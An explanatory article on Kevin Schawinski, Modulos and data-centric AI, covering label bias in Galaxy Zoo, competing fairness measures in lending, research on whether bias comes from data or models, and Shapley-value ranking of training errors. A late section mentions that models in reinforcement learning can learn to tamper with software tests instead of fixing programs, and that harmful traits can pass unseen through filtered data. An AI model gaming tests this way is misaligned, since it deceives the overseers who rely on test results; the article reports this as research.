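# Kevin Schawinski on data-centric AI: data quality and bias as sources of AI risk

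## Who Kevin Schawinski is and why he puts data first

Kevin Schawinski is a Swiss astrophysicist who left academic research to run Modulos, a software company in Zurich. He advocates data-centric AI, which means improving an AI system mainly by improving its data while leaving the model largely as it is. Machine learning systems learn patterns from examples, called training data, instead of following rules written by developers. They also learn the errors in those examples, so Schawinski argues that people who build AI should spend most of their effort on the data. He is concerned about discrimination, unreliable performance and legal trouble for the companies that use AI.

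He also has a commercial stake in the matter through Modulos, which first sold a platform for finding flaws in training data and now sells software that helps companies comply with AI laws. Schawinski has put his name to few statements about data. Much of the reasoning comes from unsigned company texts, which sometimes contain stronger claims than his.

### From Galaxy Zoo to Modulos

As a young researcher at Oxford, Schawinski had a million images of galaxies to sort by shape. According to KCRW's radio feature *crowdsourcing citizen science*, he sorted 50,000 in a week, then told a colleague, Chris Lintott, in a pub that he was not looking forward to the rest. Their solution was Galaxy Zoo, a website where members of the public did the sorting. The two set it up in 2007, as Banks recounts in *Chris Lintott* (2013), a Physics World profile. By the end of November 2007, 85,276 people had cast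 more than 36 million votes on 893,212 galaxies.

The volunteers also recorded which way the arms of each spiral galaxy wind. If the universe has no preferred direction, clockwise and anticlockwise spirals should be about equally common as seen from Earth. But among galaxies on which more than 80% of voters agreed, volunteers labeled 18,471 as anticlockwise and 17,100 as clockwise. That gap is far too large to be due to chance, so either the universe has a preferred direction or the labels were biased.

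Land, Slosar and colleagues, including Schawinski, settled the question with mirror images in *Galaxy Zoo* (2008). For each of 91,303 galaxies, they added three new versions of the picture to the website, one in black and white and two mirrored. Mirroring turns a clockwise spiral into an anticlockwise one, so a real surplus of anticlockwise galaxies should have become a surplus of clockwise votes. Instead, anticlockwise still led on the mirrored pictures, with an average of 5.9% of the votes to 5.6% for clockwise, compared with 6.0% and 5.5% on the unmirrored ones. The shares are small because most galaxies show no clear spiral. The skew therefore came from the volunteers' perception or from the design of the website, and the researchers could not tell which. When they took a random sample and kept only the galaxies that passed the 80% test both before and after mirroring, the two directions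 tied at 739 each.

Hardly any individual label was wrong, because some 35 strangers would have had to make the same mistake for a galaxy to enter the sample under the wrong direction. But anticlockwise spirals got slightly more votes, so they cleared the 80% bar slightly more often. Hayes, Davis and Silva (2016), in *On the nature and correction of the spurious S-wise spiral galaxy*, later worked out where the extra votes came from. Volunteers almost never disagreed about direction, but they did disagree about whether a faint galaxy had spiral arms at all, and in those doubtful cases the people who saw arms leaned towards anticlockwise. When Hayes and colleagues used a program that did not use direction to choose which galaxies counted as spirals, the anticlockwise surplus vanished, even though humans still judged the direction.

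So a person checking the labels one by one would have passed nearly all of them and missed the problem, which was in the selection. Undercounting clockwise galaxies in a survey harms nobody, but a bank's file of past loans can go wrong in the same way, with every entry correct but the wrong mix of customers. Schawinski does not make this comparison in his statements on data-centric AI.

He joined ETH Zurich, the Swiss federal university, as an assistant professor in 2012, according to The Org's short biography, *Kevin Schawinski*. By 2017 he was working with computer scientists as neural networks were starting to take over the sorting of galaxies. He said of the volunteers, "We still need them", in an interview with the science journalist Christian Weber for the magazine of the Swiss National Science Foundation. The volunteers could classify small groups of galaxies, and image-recognition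 programs could learn from those and then catalogue billions. He co-founded Modulos in June 2018, according to the company directory startup.ch. He has been its chief executive since.

### Two ways to improve an AI system

In the scheme Schawinski described to Weber, the volunteers' answers would serve as labels. A label is the answer that goes with a training example, such as "spiral" for a picture of a galaxy or "defaulted" for a past loan. During training, software adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The trained model then gives answers for unlabeled cases, such as a new loan applicant.

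When the results are poor, developers can keep the data and change the model or the training method, for example by trying another type of model, making it larger, or tuning its settings. This is model-centric AI. Data-centric developers leave the model mostly alone and improve the training examples. They correct wrong labels, write clearer instructions so that different people label the same thing the same way, and collect more of the cases that the model gets wrong. Then they retrain the model, look at the remaining errors, and repeat the process.

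Academic researchers have a good reason to work the first way. Raschka points out in his textbook *Machine Learning Q and AI* that they usually want to know whether a new method beats older ones, so they compare the methods on existing benchmark datasets. If the data changed along with the method, nobody could tell which had produced the gain. A company that wants a working system for its own customers does not have this constraint.

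The recent popularity of the data-centric approach goes back to Andrew Ng, one of the best-known figures in machine learning, who campaigned for it in 2021. In March of that year, the blog post *Data excellence as a first-class citizen of AI* (gunnhildsp, 2021) already cited his webinar "From model-centric to data-centric AI". The concern is older than the name. The same post discusses an interview study of 53 people who build AI for high-stakes fields such as maternal health. The study examined "data cascades", in which an early problem with the data sets off a chain of later ones. Raschka reports that many practitioners worked this way before anyone coined the term. He suspects the term was meant to make "caring about data quality" attractive again, since people tend to see collecting and cleaning data as thankless. Modulos also adopted the label and was building its marketing around it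 by 2022.

### The argument for data first

Schawinski stated this view in his own name in 2022, when Modulos launched its data-centric platform. In the press release, reproduced in MarTech Series' *Modulos Launches a Data-Centric AI Platform*, he described the goal as getting developers to put less work into adjusting models and more into the examples that models learn from. "AI trained on flawed data can't result in accurate and trustworthy models", he said, so "most of the human effort in building AI systems should focus on data quality".

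That is a conclusion with only one premise. The company's unsigned texts supply the other premises, and the argument is best judged as a whole.

In a release of 28 November, Modulos (2022) says that modern models inherit the noise and biases of their training data, and that these flaws ultimately limit how well the models perform in the real world. Noise is random error, while bias is a systematic error or skew, in the data or the model, that can disadvantage a group of people. Suppose a lender's staff have sometimes recorded repaid loans as defaults, more often for women than for men. A model that learns from these records will treat women as worse risks than they are. A more powerful model won't fix this, because it will reproduce the records more faithfully. A routine test won't reveal the fault either if the test cases come from the same files, because the model's wrong answers will match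 the wrong labels and count as correct. Modulos does not spell out this last point, but it is probably the best reason to look at the data first.

According to Modulos's profile on startup.ch, software can now search for a good model. In automated machine learning, or AutoML, a program trains many candidate models on the same data, compares their scores and keeps the best. The profile infers that if this works, a company gains little by paying specialists to do the same search by hand, and the data is what still limits performance. Another company profile, at the conference Applied Machine Learning Days, leaves out automated search and says only that data quality limits how well models work. People should then spend their time where software cannot yet replace them and where there is most left to gain, which is why Schawinski puts data first.

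Schawinski's premise, as he words it, is that flawed data is enough to spoil a model. He does not say that good data is enough to make a good one. *AI Fairness in the EU AI Act*, an unsigned Modulos company article, makes that stronger claim, or nearly does. It denies that models are inherently unfair and calls them "simply a reflection of the data". If that were right, a developer's decisions about the model could not add bias of their own, but there is good evidence that they can. This objection to the company's sentence does not automatically apply to Schawinski's premise, which is a much weaker claim.

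Even so, "can't" is too strong. Every large dataset has flaws, and people build useful things from them, as the Galaxy Zoo team did. Land and colleagues measured the skew in the volunteers' votes, then lowered the agreement required to count a galaxy as clockwise from 80% to 78%, which evened out the two counts. This supports Schawinski to the extent that it took close study of the data, but they corrected the skew by changing the decision rule and left every vote unchanged.

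The claim about automated model search is most plausible for a bank or an insurer with a table of customer records and a standard question to answer, because many suitable types of model already exist and a program can try them. It is much less plausible for a laboratory inventing a new kind of model. Schawinski doesn't make this distinction and refers to "building AI systems" in general. Modulos's customers were like the bank or insurer, so the advice suits them better than it suits the field as a whole.

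Two statistics in the launch release deserve some suspicion: that data scientists spend up to 80% of their time curating, inspecting and cleaning data, and that only 13% of AI applications ever go into use. A copy of the release at DP Tribune credits the first to the Harvard Business Review's website and the second to VentureBeat, a technology news site. If the 80% figure is right, data scientists already put most of their effort into data, as Schawinski recommends. The release's main criticism seems to be that they read through records without knowing which ones matter. Modulos was selling a way to find the training examples that most affect a model's performance, so that the same work would take less time. The 13% figure alone doesn't show that bad data was to blame, because a project can also fail for lack of money or because of a legal opinion.

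### Whether he still argues this

Since then Schawinski's public statements have gradually shifted to law and governance. Before the European Union passed its AI Act, Modulos announced a partnership with AI LSC, a consulting firm for AI and compliance. Schawinski's quotation there is about legal requirements and "trustworthy AI systems", while the unsigned text around it still includes a promise to find errors, noise and biases in data. When the European Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, Modulos (2024) published a statement in which he praised the move from voluntary guidelines to binding rules and stressed the need to reduce "potential harms to citizens and society", but did not mention data quality.

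In July 2025 the company raised 8.7 million Swiss francs. In the funding announcement, published in Journal of Cyber Policy as *Modulos Raises CHF 8.7M Pre-Series A to Scale AI Governance Platform* (2025), he said that organisations can no longer treat compliance as an afterthought. That September he gave a talk on how to report digital risk to company boards. The speaker biography from the organiser, GRC World Forums, describes his work as making AI systems "safe, compliant, and aligned with business objectives". By November 2026 he was also helping to write the technical standards for the AI Act as an expert on the European committee responsible for them, according to Modulos' *EU AI Act compliance, one AI system at a time*. That page lists eight duties for a loan-scoring system, one of which is checking training data for bias.

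In these later statements, he neither repeats nor retracts the claim that most human effort should go into data. He may well still believe it. He now says publicly that companies need to manage AI risk and be able to prove that they have done so, which someone could believe without thinking that data matters more than anything else.

### What "discrimination risk" can mean

The November 2022 release contains one more statement by Schawinski. The platform, he said there, would help people "build AI that's trustworthy and minimizes discrimination risk". To minimise a risk one has to measure it, and fairness has several measures that can disagree about the same model. Modulos' *Exploring AI Fairness in Consumer Lending*, a company article, explains the main ones through a model that decides who gets a personal loan. Three of them matter most:

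- **Statistical parity** holds when each group receives the favourable decision at the same rate. For loans, the same share of each group gets approval, whether or not those people would repay.
- **Equalized odds** holds when true positive rates and false positive rates are the same for each group. The true positive rate is the share of people who would repay that the model approves. The false positive rate is the share of people who would not repay that the model approves all the same.
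- **Predictive parity** holds when those who receive the favourable decision turn out to merit it at the same rate in each group. Of the people with loans, the same share in each group pays the money back.

The groups usually differ in a protected attribute, such as gender or ethnic origin, and the law restricts treating people differently based on it. In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each have 100 loan applicants, of whom 80 in A and 50 in B would repay. In both groups, the model approves 90% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not.

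| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 80 | 50 |
| Applicants who would not repay | 20 | 50 |
| Approved, and would repay | 72 | 45 |
| Approved, and would not repay | 4 | 10 |
| Share of all applicants approved | 76% | 55% |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 94.7% | 81.8% |

The model satisfies equalized odds exactly. In both groups, applicants who would repay have a 90% chance of getting a loan, and applicants who would default are approved at the same rate. The model fails the other two measures. It approves 55% of group B and 76% of group A, a ratio of 72%, which is below the 80% that the Modulos article gives as the lowest ratio acceptable in US labour law. The lender also sees 18.2% of its group B borrowers default, compared with 5.3% in group A, and might argue that the model approves group B applicants too readily.

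The particular numbers are not to blame. Write *r* for the share of a group that would repay, *t* for the true positive rate and *f* for the false positive rate. Then:

- share of the group approved = *rt* + (1 − *r*)*f*
- share of approved applicants who repay = *rt* / (*rt* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups and *r* is not, the approval rates must differ unless *t* equals *f*, in which case the model does not distinguish good risks from bad ones. The repayment rates among borrowers must also differ unless *f* is zero and the model never approves a bad risk. Real credit models fall between those extremes.

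Forcing one of the failed measures to hold breaks equalized odds. To bring group B up to 76 approvals, the lender would have to approve at least 26 people who would not repay, because only 50 would. The false positive rate in group B would then be at least 52%, compared with 20% in group A, and at most 65.8% of group B's borrowers would repay. Predictive parity is also hard to reach. To achieve it while approving 90% of good risks in group B, the lender would have to cut the false positive rate there from 20% to 5%, which would require a model much more accurate for group B than for group A. A stricter cut-off for group B could also achieve predictive parity, but the lender would then refuse more people who would have repaid.

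According to the Modulos article, the choice depends on the problem, the law and the organisation's values. The article also warns that equal approval rates can reinforce old disadvantages if nothing else changes for the group concerned.

The data-first argument depends heavily on why only half of group B would repay. If that figure comes from bad records and the true number is 80, as in group A, correcting the records would remove the conflict, because all three measures hold at once when repayment rates and error rates are equal. But if the records are accurate, the two groups really do differ, perhaps because one has had lower wages for decades. Cleaning the data won't make the measures agree in that case, so somebody still has to decide which of them the model should meet.

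## How much AI bias comes from the data

Whether cleaner records would help the lender with groups A and B depends on where the difference between the groups comes from. To investigate this, researchers can keep the data, change the model, and see whether the disadvantaged group fares any better. They can also keep the model, damage the data in a known way, and see how much worse the group fares.

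The results are relevant to two claims. Schawinski's claim is that flawed data is enough to spoil a model. The stronger claim, from the unsigned Modulos article on fairness and the AI Act, is that models simply reflect their data. One clear case in which the model itself added bias would refute only the stronger claim.

### Thin credit files

The best evidence for the data view comes from American mortgages. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) examined how well a widely used credit score predicts default. They studied the credit records of 50 million people and matched them to marketing data, from which they estimated each person's ethnic background. Lenders never find out whether the people they turn away would have repaid, so the researchers checked whether applicants fell at least 90 days behind on another debt, such as a car loan or a credit card, within two years.

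They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the score ranks an applicant who will default as riskier than one who will not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect score gives 1. The AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

American law keeps ethnic origin out of credit scoring, so one formula has to serve everybody, and most of the people whose data shaped it belong to the majority. To test whether this caused the gap, Blattner and Nelson built their own models from the records of 364,979 mortgage applicants. They trained a separate model for each group, and in another test they gave the smaller group as much weight as the larger one. Neither change made a real difference to the gap. The separate models used much the same variables in much the same way,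 so there was little to gain from tailoring them.

The credit files explained far more. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts on file and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority consumers were about twice as likely to have only one or two. A past default also made people harder to predict, and minority applicants were more likely to have one. The researchers sorted applicants' files into nine types and calculated that between 46% and 53% of the gap arose because disadvantaged groups had more of the uninformative types.

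Stanford HAI's *How Flawed Data Aggravates Inequality in Credit* (2021) presents this as an estimate that thicker and more varied credit files could remove half of the disparity in accuracy. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody tested it by adding data to the files, and people with thin files may differ from others in ways that no record shows. The paper also reports a similar figure for loan approvals, which is easy to confuse with the one for accuracy. In a simulation of the mortgage market, making the scores equally precise for all groups reduced the disparities in approval by up to 50%.

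Most of the remaining gap in accuracy was among people with no default on record. Adding data on payday loans did not shrink it. Blattner and Nelson suspect that some groups have less stable incomes, which would make a first default hard to predict. They count this as "data bias" too, although no improvement to the data would remove it.

The study therefore gives lenders a good reason to look at the data before the model. It is less helpful to someone who wants to clean training data, because a thin credit file lacks information but contains no errors. Even with perfect training examples, a bank would know little about an applicant with a thin file. Past refusals are part of the reason these files are thin, and each new refusal keeps them thin. In the Stanford HAI article, Blattner suggests that banks could lend to some people with low scores and see who repays. That would improve the data,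 but banks would have to risk money on new loans rather than correct old records.

### Missing people and wrong labels

In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) deliberately damaged the training data from seven public datasets, using one of them for two comparisons. In some runs they removed part or all of the disadvantaged group. In others they kept everyone but changed some of that group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones. They then tested the models on unaltered data and compared the groups' true positive rates. This table gives the gap between the two groups, in percentage points, for four of the eight comparisons. For the X-rays, a diagnosis counts as the favourable label because it leads to treatment.

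| What the model predicts, and for whom | Data left alone | Whole group missing | 20% of favourable labels changed | All favourable labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, women and men | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| Disease on chest X-rays, women and men | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Good credit risk, people up to 25 and over 25 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 |
| Employment, ethnic minorities and majority | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

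Leaving out the whole group widened the gap significantly in only two of the eight comparisons and narrowed it in one. Changing all the favourable labels widened the gap significantly in six. In the income data, mislabeling one high-earning woman in five did as much damage as leaving out all the women.

A model trained on men will also work for women if the same facts predict the outcome in the same way for both groups. Blattner and Nelson found this kind of similarity between groups in credit. Wrong labels are worse than leaving a group out of the training data because they teach the model something false about one group.

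The model can reproduce that falsehood only if it can distinguish members of the group from other people. It usually can, even if developers delete the protected attribute, because other features correlate with that attribute and serve as proxies. In the income data, a program that predicted people's gender from the other columns reached an AUC of 0.93. In the employment data, the equivalent figure for ethnic origin was only 0.68, and even the most extreme mislabeling had no significant effect on the gap. Instead, the model's predictions became less favorable for both groups, because it could not separate them well.

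A proxy alone is therefore weaker evidence of unfairness than some researchers suggest. In *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026) examined 30,000 records of credit card customers in Taiwan. Their credit models did well on the standard fairness measures, but the researchers could partly recover gender from the other features, with an AUC of up to 0.65. They regard this as proof of hidden discrimination, but the signal is modest, and how much harm it does probably depends on whether the labels are also biased.

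This complicates the common advice to collect more representative data. If a lender's staff have recorded women's repaid loans as defaults, more records on women from the same staff will add more false defaults, so the labels need checking first. Ceccon and colleagues go further and argue that leaving the group out of training can be better even when only 20% of the labels are changed. Their results hardly support this, because the difference was clearly larger than the ordinary variation between runs in only one of the eight comparisons.

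They also warn against using their results as an excuse to neglect inclusion. Good data on disadvantaged groups is often scarce, and they recommend saving it for testing. That is sensible, because nobody would see the gap if the test data left those groups out. But testing won't expose biased labels if the test data has the same bias.

### What the model adds

The credit researchers and Ceccon and colleagues trained their models for accuracy. Companies also want models that are small, are cheap or protect privacy, and Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argues that pursuing these goals can add to bias. *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (Hooker, 2021) disputes almost exactly the view in the Modulos article, that a model merely reflects its data.

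Hooker argues that developers can seldom remove all the bias from a dataset, because they would need to know which characteristics matter and have labels for those characteristics and all their proxies across millions of pictures or pages of text. Some bias will stay in the data, and the design of the model then affects how much harm it does. For example, neural networks tend to learn rare and difficult cases late in training, so stopping early mainly reduces accuracy on those cases. Some methods of protecting privacy also reduce accuracy most for groups with few examples, and Hooker cites losses for darker-skinned faces and for tweets in African-American English.

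Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues had tested another such choice in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020). They trained a network to recognise whether celebrities in photographs were blond, then compared it with "pruned" versions, made smaller by removing most of the network's internal numbers. With 95% removed, overall accuracy fell only from 94.7% to 93.4%. But the share of non-blond men whom the network mistook for blond rose by half, from 0.93% to about 1.4%, while the equivalent share for women rose by only 6%. The training pictures were the same throughout, so the data cannot account for this change, and the Modulos article is wrong on this point.

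The experiment also shows how much the data can matter. Blond men made up less than 1% of the training pictures, and the full network missed 63% of them, compared with 19% of blond women. Pruning raised those figures to about 68% and 27%. The large gap existed before pruning, most likely because the network had seen so few blond men, and pruning narrowed it slightly. Under-representation seems to have done serious harm here, unlike in most of the datasets that Ceccon and colleagues tried. Hooker complains that people who design models use the "data problem" as a reason to leave bias to somebody else, but she does not ask anyone to ignore the data.

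Pruning can have a much larger effect on language models, which produce text. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, tested three of them on 12,148 questions about people. Each question gave too little information to answer, so the right reply was some form of "unknown". When the researchers pruned half of one model, Mistral-7B, using a method designed to preserve its abilities, it predicted text almost as well as before, but its share of stereotyped answers rose from 28% to 52%, well above the one in three that random guessing would produce. The other two models showed almost no increase at that level. At 70% pruning, all three gave many more stereotyped answers than before, but their text prediction had also clearly deteriorated.

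Rath and Maliakkal think that pruning weakens a model's ability to detect when it lacks information, so the model relies on patterns from its training text. If so, the stereotypes came from the data, but pruning brought them out. An engineer who checked only the usual measure of quality would have missed the problem in Mistral-7B.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

The hardest case to classify is a health algorithm that affected millions of American patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined software that helped hospitals choose patients for extra care. Patients in the top 3% of risk scores qualified automatically, and doctors helped decide about many of the others. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, Black patients at the threshold for automatic selection had 26% more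 chronic illnesses than White patients with the same score.

The algorithm predicted how much a patient would cost, as a stand-in for how ill the patient would be. It predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. But Black patients had less access to care, so hospitals spent less on them than on equally ill White patients, and the algorithm gave them lower scores. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

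Specialists disagree about how to classify such a mistake. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, place the choice and measurement of labels in the data generation stage, and Ceccon and colleagues count biased labels as a data bias. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* puts the same health algorithm under "model definition and design". Any estimate of how much bias "comes from the data" depends on this classification. A similar disagreement affects the credit study, where Blattner and Nelson blame the model when a minority has too few training examples but note that other researchers blame the data.

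The manufacturer and the researchers reduced the algorithm's bias by 86% on one measure, Chicago Booth reports, by changing what it predicted from costs to a combination of costs and active chronic conditions. Correcting the records would not have fixed the algorithm, because every bill could have been right. A better model would have predicted costs more accurately without being fairer.

That repair was data-centric because it changed the labels, so it supports Schawinski's advice about where to put the effort. It fits his stated reason, flawed data, less well. The cost data recorded costs accurately, but somebody had made a poor decision about what to predict. Noticing that mistake requires knowing how hospitals treat patients, and looking for faulty entries won't reveal it.

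Every label involves a decision like this. Blattner and Nelson had to decide what counted as a default. If they had counted a single missed card payment, they would have caught more of the people who later defaulted on a mortgage, but also many who did not. They chose 90 days past due, as the credit industry does, but they could not have confirmed that this was right by inspecting the records.

How hospitals used the health scores also mattered. The scores would have worked about equally well for Black and White patients if hospitals had used them only to forecast next year's bills, but they became unfair when hospitals used them to decide who needed help.

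Clean data also does not settle which fairness measure a system should meet. The Modulos article on consumer lending advises against judging a lender by true positive rates alone, because they ignore bad loans, and considers predictive parity appropriate when a default costs much more than a good loan earns. Those are judgments about who should bear the consequences of mistakes. The article leaves the choice partly to the organisation's values, which is hard to reconcile with the company's other article. If a lender's values help determine which model counts as fair, fairness cannot depend only on the data.

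### Two tests on language models

The claim that a model's faults come from its training data can also be tested on risks that now worry AI developers, such as dangerous knowledge and hidden misbehaviour. The two studies below concern faults other than discrimination, and Schawinski is not known to have spoken about either.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, offers the strongest support for the data view. The researchers removed text on topics relevant to biological weapons before training language models from scratch. The resulting models lacked the dangerous knowledge but performed as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tasks. They still lacked most of that knowledge after the researchers deliberately trained them on up to 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of the kind of material that had been removed. Safeguards added after the main training usually fail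 after much less training of this kind. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in a question, so controlling the training data did not fully determine what they could do in use.

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues showed that inspecting data has limits. They gave one model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out any reference to the trait and trained a second model on what was left. The second model became fond of owls too, and harmful tendencies were passed on in the same way. The trait did pass through the data, which supports Schawinski's view, but a person reading the numbers would have found nothing to correct. The effect also disappeared when the two models had different starting points, so checking the data alone could not show whether it would harm a particular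 model.

Both studies concern models that learn from a fixed set of examples. In reinforcement learning, which often comes later in training, a model makes its own attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. If the score depends on passing software tests, for example, a model can learn to tamper with the tests instead of fixing the program. The flaw is then in the scoring that people chose, and there are no labeled examples to clean.

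## How Modulos's software searched training data for errors and bias

A bank with a file of past loans does have labeled examples to clean, and in June 2022 Modulos launched a platform for companies in that position. Claudio Bruderer (2022), the company's head of product, set out the steps in the release note for version 1.0.0, and his notes for later versions fill in some details. The procedure went like this:

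1. The user uploads training data and validation data, which are separate examples for scoring the models. The software computes statistics and warns of problems such as many empty fields.
2. Automated machine learning trains a range of candidate models.
3. The user picks one for its accuracy, speed or size, and measures it more closely.
4. The user sets a goal, such as higher accuracy or a smaller gap in equalized odds between men and women.
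5. The software ranks the training examples by how much each one helps or hurts that goal, and recommends which to clean first.
6. People who know the data review the worst examples and correct or remove them.
7. The software retrains the model on the new data. The user goes round again until the model meets the goal or stops improving, then downloads it.

Ordinary automated machine learning stops after step 3. Modulos's selling point was the ranking in step 5. The ranking depends on the goal, because the same example can improve accuracy but reduce fairness. Version 1.0.0 offered equalized odds as a goal, and Bruderer announced that version 1.1.1 added statistical parity and predictive parity. From version 1.1.2, according to Bruderer, users could select part of the ranking and see how those records differed from the others. If most of the harmful loan records came from one branch, for instance,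 that would suggest that the problem had started there.

### How the ranking works

The obvious way to measure a training example's effect is to remove it, retrain the model and see how the score changes, but this can fail when errors come in groups. In a 2022 talk, *Building Machine Learning Systems for the Era of Data-Centric AI*, Ce Zhang gave the example of a dataset with two bad records, either of which is enough to spoil the model. Removing one leaves the other, so the score stays the same and both look harmless. Zhang was then a computer scientist at ETH Zurich, and Seedtable, a directory of startups, lists him as a founder of Modulos alongside Schawinski and Simone Severini.

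The Shapley value avoids this problem. It is a training example's average contribution to a model's score over all orders in which the examples could be added. The idea comes from game theory, where it divides a team's joint winnings among the members, and Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *Data Shapley*, applied it to training data. For example *i* in a training set of *n* examples, the value is:

φ(*i*) = (1/*n*) × Σ [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)] / C(*n* − 1, |*S*|)

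*v*(*S*) is the validation score of a model trained only on the subset *S*, and the sum runs over every subset that leaves out *i*. C(*n* − 1, |*S*|) is the number of such subsets with the same size as *S*, so each subset size counts equally.

Take two good records, A and B, and a mislabeled one, C. Suppose the model scores 0.50 with no data, 0.70 with A or B alone, and 0.40 with C alone. A and B together give 0.80, C with either of them gives 0.60, and all three give 0.75. There are six possible orders:

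| Order of adding | A contributes | B contributes | C contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| A, C, B | 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.10 |
| B, A, C | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.05 |
| B, C, A | 0.15 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| C, A, B | 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.10 |
| C, B, A | 0.15 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| **Average** | **0.167** | **0.167** | **−0.083** |

The averages add up to 0.25, which is the whole gain from 0.50 to 0.75. C has a negative value, so it goes to the top of the cleaning list. Removing it would raise the score to 0.80, and correcting its label might raise it further.

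With 1,000 records, the formula uses 2⁹⁹⁹ subsets to value each one, a number with 301 digits. Ghorbani and Zou instead estimate the values by adding records in a sample of random orders, stopping each pass once new records barely change the score. They tested this on three datasets with mislabeled examples, using a different model for each, and inspected the lowest-valued examples first. They found the errors with fewer inspections than when they ranked examples by the effect of leaving each one out, which did little better than random checking for two of the three models.

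The platform also had a module for influence functions, a quicker method that avoids retraining. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought the method from statistics into modern machine learning. The software uses the slope and curvature of the model's error to calculate how the model's internal numbers would shift if one training example counted very slightly more, and from that how the error on a test case would change. Reversing the sign and scaling the result estimates the effect of removing the example. The mathematics assumes a smooth error curve with a single lowest point, which neural networks don't have, but Koh and Liang found the estimates useful for them too. For a simple model that recognizes handwritten digits, the predicted effects of removing the 500 most influential examples closely matched the effects of removing them and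 retraining. Because the method approximates leaving out one example, it can also miss errors that come in groups.

Both methods measure whether a record helps the model agree with some other set of records, not whether the record is true. If a lender's validation data contains the same false records of women defaulting as its training data, a correct record of a woman who repaid can get a low value and the false records a high one. This is a realistic danger, because Bruderer's first step is to upload "your dirty training and validation datasets".

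### Zhang's research on DataScope

Zhang and other researchers worked on the amount of computation needed to calculate Shapley values in a system called DataScope. DataScope does not appear in Bruderer's release notes. The DataScope results are evidence about the general method and may not match what Modulos's customers got.

To rank training examples, Karlaš, Dao and colleagues (2022) replaced the real model with a much simpler one in *Data Debugging with Shapley Importance over End-to-End Machine Learning Pipelines*. The simple model gives each new case the most common label among the few training examples most similar to it. Adding an example changes the answer only if it displaces one of those neighbours, so a program can count the subsets in which this happens instead of training a model on each. DataScope also traces every prepared training example back to its source, since companies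 usually join tables and rescale columns before training, and the errors tend to be in the original files.

The researchers flipped labels in samples of 1,000 training examples, including census records, pictures of clothes and newsgroup posts. They then corrected the labels in the order that each method recommended. DataScope's order raised accuracy about as quickly as the sampling methods did, and sometimes faster. DataScope computed its order 100 to 1,000 times faster than they did for logistic regression, a simple statistical model, and up to 10,000 times faster for a model that combines many decision trees. In a later test on census data, reported in *Data Debugging with Shapley Importance over Machine Learning Pipelines* (Karlaš, Dao and colleagues, 2024), computing the ranking took 1.52 seconds, compared with 611 seconds for sampling 100 random orders.

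The researchers had flipped half the labels. With only two possible answers, that made the labels no better than coin tosses, and no method could have identified the wrong ones from the training data alone. The information had to come from the validation data, which the researchers had not damaged. This makes the result impressive, but it also means that the method needs a trustworthy set of examples to start with. A lender that suspects its records are biased would have to build such a set first, perhaps by checking a few hundred old loans against the payment ledger.

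Zhang's talk gives some support to the claim that data limits what a model can do. His group trained several types of model on dirty data, and none exceeded 76% accuracy. Cleaning the data added a couple of percentage points. But in the fairness tests on DataScope, the model was still unfair when every label was correct. The researchers used two sets of American income records and measured unfairness as the gap in equalized odds between men and women. Ceccon and colleagues similarly found a gap in undamaged income data. Correcting labels in the best order for accuracy could also make the model less fair as it became more accurate.

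Setting equalized odds as the goal helped only when DataScope recomputed the ranking during the repairs. Zhang reports that accuracy then rose by at least 20 points with no loss of fairness. However, Karlaš and colleagues note that unfairness increased at the very end, when only corrections that harmed fairness were left. To keep the better fairness score, a user would have had to stop early and leave known errors in the data. In the 2024 tests, some methods failed to improve fairness even when fairness was the goal.

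When an audience member asked how to check that the importance scores are accurate, Zhang answered, "I don't know!" He explained that researchers can see whether a ranking is useful for a particular task, such as finding wrong labels, but he had no general standard for judging whether a ranking is correct.

### The company's own tests

Modulos staff ran a test on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They removed the labels from a quarter of the training images and scrambled the labels of another quarter. They then trained a model and used the platform to choose which images to clean first. According to Bruderer, 14 of the top 24 had no label, eight had a wrong one and only two were correct. Eight of the ten labeled images therefore had wrong labels, compared with the three or four that would be expected among ten labeled images chosen at random.

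After two rounds of cleaning, which covered 40% of the training images, the model was as accurate as one trained on fully clean data. Half the images had started with a missing or wrong label, so at least a tenth of the training set must still have been faulty. This is a good result for a customer who wants to save time, but it is also a counterexample to Schawinski's statement that flawed data "can't" produce an accurate model. Bruderer does not report how accurate the model would have been if staff had cleaned a random 40% of the images, so the test doesn't show how much work the ranking saved.

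Scrambled labels are also much easier to find than errors caused by discrimination. A "7" labeled "2" stands out because it looks like thousands of correctly labeled sevens, and anyone who looks at the picture can see the right answer. When loan officers have misrecorded women's loans for years, the false entries resemble one another, which makes each look correct. A reviewer who sees the word "defaulted" has no picture to check it against.

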